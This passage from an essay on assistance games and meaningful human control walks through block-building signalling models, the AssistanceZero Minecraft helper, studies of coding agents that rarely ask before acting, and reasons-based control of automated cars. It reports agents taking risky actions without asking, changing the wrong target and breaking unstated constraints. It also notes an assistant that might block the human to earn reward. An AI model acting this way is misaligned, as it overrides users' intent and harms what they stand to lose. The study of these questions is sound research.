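When her choices were close to random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products. She would still make the final selection, but with only one option. The file-deleting robot bypasses its user openly, whereas someone who sees a single product may not realise there were others. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could have assistants tell people when something is being withheld and let them see it anyway. In the CUDA example, the robot could leave the incompatible versions on the list and mark them, so that someone with an unusual reason to want one could still choose it.

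## Building with blocks: how a robot interprets what the human does

In the earlier games, the human influenced the robot by approving its proposals, giving it orders or pushing its arm. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a task in which she can influence the robot only by doing her share of the work. How much influence she has depends on what the robot assumes about her motives.

A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which one she wants. She has put down the first block, the robot has put a second on top of it, and each has one block left. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block scores 1, and each misplaced block scores −1.

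| Her block | Robot's block | Score if she wants the low shape | Score if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The human places her block first. The robot's prior belief that she wants the low shape is b.

### The most a literal robot can learn

A literal robot assumes that the human places her block as she would if she were working alone. Suppose it also assumes that she almost never makes a mistake. If she wants the low shape, the side is her only good move, so she makes it practically every time. If she wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, since she could add the other block later, so she chooses each half the time. When the robot sees her place the block at the side, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief in the low shape of:

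(b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the most that one move can raise the robot's belief in the low shape. Her only other move, a block on top, would rule that shape out. A robot that allowed for more mistakes would learn less from a block at the side. If b is 0.2, its belief rises only to 1/3.

The robot then places the last block. If its new belief in the low shape is p, its expected score from the table is 2p for the side and 2(1 − p) for the top, so it chooses the side only if p is above one half. When she has put her block at the side, p is 2b/(1 + b), which exceeds one half only if b is above 1/3. If b is lower than that, the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it by placing its block at the side.

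So a human who wants the low shape cannot get it from a robot that starts below 1/3, however well she plays. This can happen even when the robot is not very sure what she wants. In the example, it is only two-thirds sure that she wants the tall shape, and it would expect to gain two-thirds of a point if it could ask her.

The paper considers only these two moves. It mentions that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing if it saw something it could not explain, such as a block placed far from the others. The human might therefore be able to prevent the wrong shape by making a senseless move, but that wouldn't get her the right one. The ceiling also exists in tasks with more than two goals, whenever the best move for her goal is also a best move for another goal.

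### Reading the move as a signal

A pragmatic robot assumes that the human chooses her move partly to inform it. The name comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose particular words over others. To work out what the human would do, the robot models her as predicting how a literal robot would respond. This literal robot usually makes the move that looks best to it, but sometimes makes the other one.

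Suppose b is 0.2 again and the imagined robot has a noise level of 1. It would place its block at the side 34 per cent of the time if she had placed hers at the side, and on top 12 per cent of the time if she had placed hers on top. Her expected scores are then:

| Her block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Her best move now depends on which shape she wants. If she wants the low shape, she should still choose the side. If she wants the tall shape, she should put the block on top, because that leaves the literal robot certain of her goal, and it makes fewer mistakes when it is certain.

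If the human is almost perfectly rational, a pragmatic robot that sees her place a block at the side can be practically certain that she wants the low shape, even if it thought this very unlikely before. It then completes the low shape by placing its own block at the side. If she places her block on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape, which it also completes by placing its block at the side.

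This result depends on three conditions. Each goal must have a signal that no other goal shares, signalling must not lower the score the pair can reach, and the human must be close to perfectly rational. The second condition holds here because both of her signals still allow the pair to reach the full score of 2. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that, under these conditions, one round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies for the rest of the game. Computing them is no harder than if the robot knew the goal from the start.

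The condition on rationality is the most demanding. A human who wants the tall shape gains only 0.44 by choosing the top, so she has to notice a fairly small difference. If the robot assumes her noise level is 0.1, then by the paper's formulas it is 95 per cent sure of the low shape after a block at the side. Its confidence falls to 62 per cent at 0.25 and to only 42 per cent at 0.5, so at 0.5 it builds the tall shape, as the literal robot did. Yet a person with a noise level of 0.5 still chooses fairly well, making the right choice 88 per cent of the time when one point is at stake.

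The signal also depends on the imagined literal robot making some mistakes. The fewer it makes, the less the human gains by choosing the top, and the more rational she has to be for her choice to carry the signal. If the robot made none, a human who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer the top, and the signal would disappear.

### The same human, understood in two ways

Suppose the human wants the low shape and places her block at the side. Her reason and her move are the same whichever robot she works with, but she gets the low shape only with the pragmatic one.

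The two robots are equally reactive, but they differ in receptivity because they draw different conclusions from the same block. For the human, though, the result is the same as if the literal robot had understood what she meant and refused to act on it.

The task also shows that asking only whether the robot's action would change if her reason changed can be misleading. When she places a block at the side, the literal robot places one on top, and when she places hers on top, it places one at the side. Each response cancels the effect of her choice, so she gets the tall shape either way. The pragmatic robot places its block at the side whatever she does, and she gets what she wants. Judging by the robot's action alone, we would conclude that the literal robot was tracking her reasons and the pragmatic one was not. The tracking condition avoids this mistake because it applies to the human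 and robot together.

The pragmatic reading goes back to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which gives an example of a robot learning from what the human doesn't do. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this and fails to make the soup, but a pragmatic robot infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and makes soup.

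In a version with four recipes and a human whose noise level was 0.2, a pair that signalled and read signals made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a pair that did neither. At a noise level of 1, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so signalling helps much less when the human is careless.

### When people do not signal

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) object that a robot may not know whether someone is trying to inform it or just doing the task. They ask whether it is worse to take a signal literally or to mistake an ordinary move for a signal.

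They prove that pairing a pragmatic robot with a human who does not signal is at least as bad as pairing a literal robot with a human who does, in any game where the two players share a payoff. The proof has three steps. A human who signals does at least as well with the pragmatic robot as with the literal one, because the pragmatic robot is her best partner. With the literal robot, she does at least as well as a human who does not signal, because she chooses her moves to suit that robot. A human who does not signal does at least as well with the literal robot as with the pragmatic one, because the literal robot is her best partner.

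The scores for the block task follow the same order. They are based on the assumptions that b is 0.2, that one person in five really wants the low shape, and that nobody makes mistakes.

| Human | Robot | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Pragmatic | 2 |
| Signals | Literal | 1.6 |
| Does not signal | Literal | 1.6 |
| Does not signal | Pragmatic | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot loses points in the last row because people who want the tall shape but aren't signalling put their block at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a request for the low shape. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better only if more than half of people signal. If only one person in twenty wanted the low shape, and the robot knew this, about nine people in ten would have to signal for it to do better.

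Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. In one condition, participants earned points only for their own route. In the other, they knew that a learner would see their route, and they earned a bonus for how well the learner then did. The robots had to work out from each route which colours were safe.

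As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that not everyone who was supposed to teach did so in the way the model assumes. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in simulations with that proportion of teachers the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90 per cent, still above the literal robot's.

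Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of how people behaved did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. Their example has three possible actions, two of which reveal the person's goal with certainty. The model that better predicts how often people choose each action is worse for inferring the goal from the third. Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

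*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do than a literal robot does, whether or not its model of them is accurate. People therefore have more control over the outcome, and the robot is less overconfident.

The block task partly supports this reply. The human can get either shape from the pragmatic robot once she knows how it interprets her, and she might learn this after one or two wrong shapes. She can't learn to get the low shape from the literal robot, because neither of her moves produces it. The pragmatic robot is also less vulnerable to a bad prior. Suppose half of people want the low shape, but the robot still starts with a b of 0.2. Even if nobody signals, the pragmatic robot scores 1.5 on average and the literal robot scores 1.

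However, a robot can respond to someone's move without responding to her reason for it. If a human wants the tall shape but puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot, and gets the low shape, her move controlled the outcome but her reason did not. The pragmatic robot can track the human's reasons if she understands how it works, but it makes accidents more likely if she doesn't.

The signals may also be less obvious than with blocks. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. A convention in which the blue button means the red object, and the red button the blue one, would work just as well if the human and the robot both followed it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a robot will.

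### A helper in Minecraft

The examples so far have had only a few possible goals, partly because calculating the best policy is very hard when there are many. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had fewer than 20.

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. The human sees a plan of a house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan helps her build it. They share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten types of block (counting air). A player has over 20,000 possible actions, though few are available at any moment. Some tasks, such as digging the foundations, require little knowledge of the plan, while decorating the house requires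 a lot.

The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

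AssistanceZero separates predicting what the human wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires knowing what each move will lead to and how good the result will be, but in an assistance game both depend on a goal the assistant can't see. From the game so far, AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and the network learns from the results.

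The assistant also needs a simulated human to train with, and the researchers compared eight models of human behaviour. Two pursued the goal efficiently, and one of them approximated the noisily rational human of the earlier games. Both predicted real people's actions poorly and built far too fast, completing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people. Other models imitated recordings of five people, who built half of their 18 houses alone and half with an expert helper. These models predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly.

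The best models combined imitation with planning, a method called piKL. The one the researchers chose had completed 75 per cent of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people. Assistants trained with the two efficient models performed worst. This matters for the off-switch game, where noisy rationality was the standard way to describe human error.

The work of Laidlaw and colleagues also suggests a way to avoid choosing between literal and pragmatic readings. Their simulated human learned from recordings of people with and without a helper, and the assistant learned to respond to what those people actually did, so the researchers did not have to assume whether people signal.

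They compared the assistant with two others, modeled on how companies train language models. One predicted the human's next action and carried it out when confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other was further trained to imitate the expert helper. The table shows results with the simulated human.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the human needed |
|---|---|---|
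| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the imitator, which learned from only nine recorded sessions with the expert. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as one step to the left, is good.

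Sixteen people then built a house with each kind of help, in random order, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a real expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the others. The relevant reason is how high she wants the walls. An assistant that took her action to be about only that one block would have left her to remove the rest herself.

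This is good evidence that a machine can track a fairly complicated goal through a person's ordinary actions, but much weaker evidence about deference. The game has no off switch and no way to ask a question, and the human can undo any mistake by breaking a block. The researchers also decided what counted as a good result, but outside the laboratory nobody can give the designer a plan of what the user wants.

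### Do language-model agents ask?

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The human and the assistant would exchange messages instead of placing blocks, and the hidden goal would be a description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This training would reward the assistant for asking questions when the task was unclear. The assistant would also gain less by deceiving the user, because the judge would know the real goal. The researchers have not tested this proposal.

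Even if the training worked, the resulting program might not reason as an assistance game prescribes. Training searches for a program that scores well on the training examples, and many different programs may do so. One might keep track of what the user could want and ask when the answer matters. Another might have learned that certain kinds of request usually call for a question. The two would behave alike in training but could differ in a new situation, just as the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow could fail on pictures without snow. The guarantees of an assistance game apply only to the first program, and designers don't know how to ensure that training produces it.

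AssistanceZero explicitly estimates the human's goal, and its designers can inspect that estimate. But it performed just as well when they turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly, without using the estimate. The network may still represent the goal somewhere, but we cannot tell from its performance alone whether it does.

Designers can train a model to ask more. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting was not enough, because models either asked about everything or asked vague questions. Their training method uses two rewards. The first depends on whether someone has labelled the request ambiguous, and the second on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second resembles the value of information in an assistance game, but a model could earn the first just by learning to recognise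 the kind of request that people label ambiguous.

One way to tell such programs apart is to vary the damage a mistake would do. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure which database its user wants to delete. If deleting the wrong one would mean a loss of 10 units, asking first avoids a loss of 1 unit on average. If it would mean a loss of 1,000, asking avoids a loss of 100. An agent whose reason for asking is the one an assistance game gives would therefore ask more often when a mistake would do more damage.

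Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they specified the intended action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

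Across five combinations of model and software, the agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs. They asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage made little difference. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0 per cent when it could spread to shared or live systems. Even the agents that asked most often went only from asking in 42 per cent of runs to asking in 47 per cent.

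Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while danger doesn't point to a missing fact. That may well be right, but it means the agents were responding to a gap in the instruction and hardly at all to what the user could lose. When the target was least clear and the agents acted anyway, they changed the wrong thing 75 per cent of the time. The study has only two levels of damage. It also doesn't include the leading models of late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

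How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. One model in this study asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with its own company's harness but in 10.5 per cent with another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found even larger differences when testing five models with four harnesses on 48 tasks. One of the DeepSeek models asked in 47 per cent of unclear runs with one harness and 3 per cent with another. The choice of harness, which a user may not know about, can therefore affect whether she gets the chance to state her reasons.

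In AM-Bench, agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs when the instructions left out the goal, but in only 4.9 per cent when the instructions left out the constraints, such as which files the agent must not open. Without the constraints, agents still completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but they broke a constraint in every task they completed.

The result resembles what happened when Rob had no feature for Alice's sister. A missing goal is hard for the agent to overlook, but when a constraint is missing, the task looks complete and the agent has no particular reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing. Still, it may seem harsh to fault an agent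 for breaking a rule that nobody told it about, and a user would soon tire of an agent that asked about every rule she might have.

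## A driver in a hurry: whether a preference is a reason

In the games so far, the preference parameter θ has stood in for the human's reasons. This did little harm with paperclips or blocks, where it hardly mattered why someone preferred one thing to another, but the reason matters more in a car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who applied the theory of meaningful human control to traffic, use the example of a dual-mode car, which can drive itself or be driven by a person. If the driver tells such a car to hurry, it learns her preference but not her reason for it.

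### Proximal and distal reasons

Baum and colleagues explain that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by their distance from the act in time and scope. The intention to brake now is a proximal reason, while the plan to get home safely, the driver's values and the norms of her society are distal ones. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* classes the intention to change whether the robot or the human makes a decision as proximal, and the plan to rescue all the victims as distal.

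A car can obey all of its driver's commands and still defeat the plan behind them. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry that it had failed to detect, and the driver died. The car would have slowed down if he had braked, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention once he had stopped watching the road.

The same thing can happen without an accident. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable, perhaps because the slot is already full, and someone who checked the refusals one at a time would find nothing wrong. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent mostly turns away students, even though the leader regards supervising them as an important duty.

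*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for such conflicts. The car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy is driving herself home and fails to slow down for an obstruction. At that point her wish to drive conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car takes over.

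This rule gives the car a lot of power over its driver, because a car that is wrong about her plan will override correct commands. The rule also assumes that the car knows her plan, and an assistance game is one way for the car to learn it.

### The order to hurry

Suppose a driver tells her car to go as fast as it can. Either she is late for a meeting or her passenger needs a hospital. The office and the hospital are on the same street, so her destination doesn't reveal her reason, and the car assigns each reason a probability of one half. She would give the same order in either case, so by Bayes' rule the order doesn't change the probabilities.

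Then the car receives a message that the meeting is cancelled. The driver hasn't seen it. If the meeting was her reason, speeding is now worth −2 to her, since she risks an accident for nothing. If the hospital was her reason, speeding is worth 8. Slowing down is worth 0 in both cases.

| What the car does | If the meeting was the reason | If the hospital was the reason | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
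| Keeps speeding | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| Slows down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks why she is in a hurry, then decides | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Before the message, the car had nothing to gain by asking, because she wanted speed either way. Now it gains 1.

A second car has recorded only that she prefers speed. Its θ does not include meetings, so the message does not change its calculations. It treats speeding as certainly good for her and drives on, for an average of 3.

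The wording of the question matters too. If the first car only proposed to keep speeding, as Rob proposed a hotel, a driver who hadn't seen the message would agree in both cases, so the deference incentive Δ would be 3 − 3 = 0. If the car tells her that the meeting is off and then lets her decide, Δ is 4 − 3 = 1. The second car could also pass on the message, but it cannot calculate that doing so is worthwhile.

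Both cars track her proximal reason, since both would slow down if she told them to, but only the first tracks her distal reason. A standard assistance game allows this because the reward depends on the state of the world as well as on θ. One value of θ can mean that speed is good as long as there is a meeting to reach, and another that speed is good as long as someone needs a doctor. Each value works like a rule that gives her preference in any circumstances, whereas "prefers speed" records her preference in only one set of circumstances.

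*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues similarly that a preference only orders two options, and that a machine that doesn't know why someone has it is unlikely to predict what she would want when the options are new. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each thing she cares about, such as punctuality or a passenger's health. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally acts. In this model, the driver's preference for speed results from the second stage, and the message about the meeting changes the inputs to the first.

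So a preference is not a reason, but a rich enough θ can represent reasons. Such a θ is hard to learn. If twenty considerations might each matter to the driver, there are about a million combinations, and finding the right one would take twenty yes-or-no questions, even if they were perfectly chosen. If the designers leave out a purpose to make learning easier, the car is like the Rob that had no feature for Alice's sister.

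The two purposes in the example are also simpler than real ones. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, reports interviews in which experts described the reasons behind driving decisions as layered, dependent on context and often simultaneous. The driver may have both a meeting and a sick passenger. A car that treats these as alternatives could then receive news about the meeting, infer that the driver is no longer in a hurry, and slow down.

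The two purposes are also not equally common. If only one such order in a hundred is for a trip to the hospital, speeding on is worth 0.01 × 8 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.9, and asking is worth 0.08. If a question lowers the payoff by more than 0.08, the car will slow down without asking, even though it sometimes has a patient on board. A designer can avoid this by putting a more realistic value on the patient's life. If speeding to the hospital is worth 800 instead of 8, speeding without asking is again better than slowing down, and asking first is worth 1.98 more.

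### What moves the driver and what counts in favour

Suppose the meeting was the driver's reason to speed. If she hasn't seen the message, she still has a *motivating* reason, which is whatever moves her to speed, but she no longer has a *normative* reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of speeding. People can also know all the facts and still be wrong about which of them count, like someone who sees that she is endangering a pedestrian and doesn't think it matters.

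This distinction applies to both proximal and distal reasons. The driver can be mistaken about whether to turn left and about whether her career is worth the hurry.

Writers on meaningful control have often treated reasons as motivating ones. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, for example, counts all of a person's intentions, goals and plans as reasons. Baum and colleagues describe a 2022 objection by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. He starts from the theories of responsibility that the tracking condition came from. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on a motivating reason whenever she takes the drug, but we doubt that she is in control, because she can't act on her good reasons to stop. Responsiveness to reasons can therefore explain control only if the reasons are normative.

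Assistance games are closer to Veluwenkamp's view than one might expect. In the hotel game, U was what the booking was worth to Alice, and her answer was only evidence of it. Similarly, the car that asks why the driver is in a hurry slows down if the meeting was the reason, because speeding is no longer good for her, even if she still believes it is.

But θ covers only what is good for the human by her own standards, and some normative reasons don't depend on that. Suppose that speeding past a school is worth 3 to the driver, that it does an expected harm of 10 to pedestrians, and that she doesn't care about them. A car that knows her θ perfectly will speed. Asking her more questions won't help, because the car has made no mistake about her. It would drive just as fast if the pavement were empty, so it doesn't track the pedestrians' safety, even though their safety is a clear reason to slow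 down.

One defence of assistance games is that θ should stand for idealised preferences, meaning what the driver would want if she knew the facts and had thought carefully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a similar approach as promising, and suggests modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. Idealised preferences deal easily with the missed message, but they help the pedestrians only if careful thought would make this driver care about them, which it might not.

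Following idealised preferences can also make a car too quick to overrule its passenger. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education. On reflection he would presumably not want to go, so a car that followed his idealised preferences would refuse. The paper questions whether it should, although it finds it entirely sensible for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. It discusses a proposal to fix in advance which moral questions a car may consider. The car might never drive across lawns except in an emergency, but leave the choice of destination to the passenger. This gives sensible answers in both cases, but only because the designers have chosen which questions the car may consider.

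Idealising the human's preferences also weakens the argument for deference, which relied on the human knowing θ. If the gambler would say yes to the casino whether or not the trip was good for him, the car can learn nothing about his idealised preferences from his answer. A car designed only to satisfy those preferences would have no more reason to let him decide than to let a lightning strike decide.

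### Reasons that are the same for everyone

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns responsibility. Some theorists use tracking to help decide who is responsible for what a system does. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, if a car reliably follows the reasons of an engineer who wrote its software or a policymaker who regulated its use, that person may share control of the car, and so may bear part of the responsibility.

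This works only if reasons belong to particular people, as some do. If I promised to collect my daughter from school, I have a reason to drive there that a stranger doesn't have. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative. But classical utilitarianism and many related theories hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, or the same for everyone. On these theories, if slowing down would spare a pedestrian, that is equally a reason for the driver, the engineer, the policymaker and someone watching from a window. Since they all share this reason, we can't determine which of them is responsible from the fact that the car tracks it.

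Veluwenkamp's argument is conditional. He claims only that many moral theories imply that normative reasons are always agent-neutral, and that ruling out those theories would be a serious drawback for a theory of control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* summarises the argument as if normative reasons were always agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp describes three responses. One is to accept that drawback and insist that at least some reasons are agent-relative. Another is to go back to motivating reasons, which are states of a particular person's mind and so belong to someone, but then the theory loses the support it drew from accounts of responsibility. The third, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to the tracing condition.

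Baum and colleagues offer a fourth answer. They argue that the reasons an AI agent should track apply to its operator because of her roles. The research leader has to protect confidential work as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. The duty of confidentiality is hers even if everyone has some reason to care about it. They accept that their answer covers only cases where someone occupies such a role. It fits the person driving a dual-mode car, who has a driver's duty to watch for pedestrians. Its implications are less clear for a passenger asleep in the back of a car that needs no driver.

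The third way out is the most convenient for the comparison with assistance games, because those games don't settle who is responsible for what the robot does either.

### When the reasons leave the choice open

Even if a machine could identify every relevant reason, those reasons might not settle what it should do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, and they don't have to be equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, but it usually wouldn't. Raz thinks people face such choices most of the time.

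The paper argues that no existing proposal for tracking deals with choices that reasons leave open. Normative reasons often leave a choice open themselves. Restricting which moral questions a machine may consider can still leave it with open choices. Ranking reasons from proximal to distal would resolve every conflict only if each reason had a number on a common scale, and there may be no such scale. An officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could calculate a best response, but only by inventing precise weights for these considerations.

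Assistance games assume such a scale, because θ assigns a number to every outcome. So for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that real preferences have gaps. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal either. The paper cites experiments suggesting that such gaps occur.

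A small example shows how this affects deference. The car can take the motorway, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for scenery, or the coast road, which scores 0 for speed and 10 for scenery. The car assumes the driver gives speed a weight between 0 and 1 and scenery the rest, with every weight equally likely. Each road then has an expected value of 5. If she chooses the road, the expected value is 7.5, so Δ is 2.5 and the car asks her.

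She picks the motorway. The car concludes that her weight on speed is above one half and that the motorway is better for her on every later trip. Δ is now zero, so if asking carries any penalty, the car never asks again. But if her reasons left the choice open, there was no weight for her answer to reveal. She might have chosen the coast road the following week, but the car no longer lets her choose.

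In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) turns this into a general objection. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If he is right, there are no correct weights to discover. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and can represent doubt only about which one it is.

One remedy is to keep the scores for speed and scenery separate, so that the car rules out a road only if another road is better on both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends representations of this kind. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the car still has to take one road. It can weigh the scores against each other after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, but nobody can answer a question about every decision. Learning how the driver would like to resolve conflicts between her values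 does not help either, since her views about that can also conflict.

This proves less than Spizzirri suggests. The driver has to take one road too, and if she picks arbitrarily, we don't conclude that she has abandoned her values. A car that chose the scenic road at random wouldn't seriously wrong her. It would need to ask her only when the scores conflict and the choice is important. If Raz is right about how common open choices are, the car might still ask many questions, but far fewer than one for every decision.

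The philosopher Ruth Chang's account of how people should make open choices, described in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, poses a harder problem for assistance games. She thinks a person can commit herself to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. Someone who commits herself to the clarinet then has most reason to play it. If Chang is right, that person's answer helps to create θ, whereas the game assumes that θ was there all along.

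On this view, the fact that the choice is hers is a reason to ask her, whether or not her answer would give the machine any information. Δ leaves this reason out. If a machine calculates that law and music are exactly equally good for her, Δ is zero, and the machine may as well choose her career itself. A designer could add a payoff for letting her decide, but would then have to assign a number to that as well.

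### A payoff for several people

The obvious way to protect the pedestrians is to include them in the payoff. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* does something like this for an automated car behind a slow cyclist, on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane. The driver wants to save time. The cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each person's reason gives every moment of a possible path a score between 0 and 1. The car's overall score for a path is:

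S = B(w) × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three people's average scores over the whole path, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, which add up to 1. B(w) is a balance factor that is 1 if the weights are equal and 0 if anyone's weight is zero.

The researchers compared four paths. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst. This may be partly because the scores are averages, so a moment of danger counts for little, while a long wait lowers the scores of both the driver and the cyclist. The car leaves a wide gap if the cyclist is given more weight, and stays behind if the policymaker is. Small changes in the weights can abruptly change which path is chosen.

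The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper gives it a value of 0.487, although the formula as printed gives about 0.40. The larger problem is that the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and can't change which path scores highest. A car that gave the driver a weight of 0.98 would do what suited her, with or without the factor. If someone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the car has no basis for choosing.

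The result therefore depends on the weights, which the paper doesn't specify. If the pedestrians at the school have a weight of w and the driver has the rest, speeding scores 3(1 − w) − 10w, which is positive when w is below 3/13, or about 0.23. A car could learn the 3 by observing the driver and perhaps the 10 by observing pedestrians, but it couldn't learn w this way, because w is not a fact about what any of them wants. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* leaves the question of whose reasons count largely to society, and says that nobody can or should settle it once and for all.

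When a car serves several people, they also have reasons to mislead it. A driver gains nothing by lying to a car that serves only her, provided she would decide correctly when asked. With equal weights at the school, an honest driver's car slows down, because speeding scores 1.5 − 5 = −3.5. If she persuades the car that speeding is worth 30 to her, the score becomes 15 − 5 = 10, and the car speeds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* counts this incentive to lie among the objections to adding up people's preferences.

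The paper proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected negotiate and agree on. A car would then slow down at the school because that is how a good driver behaves, whatever its driver wanted, and it would not need to learn anything about her. But if the standard allows speeding in an emergency, the car would still have to learn whether she is on her way to the hospital. The people who write the standard would have to decide whether the car may take her word for it.
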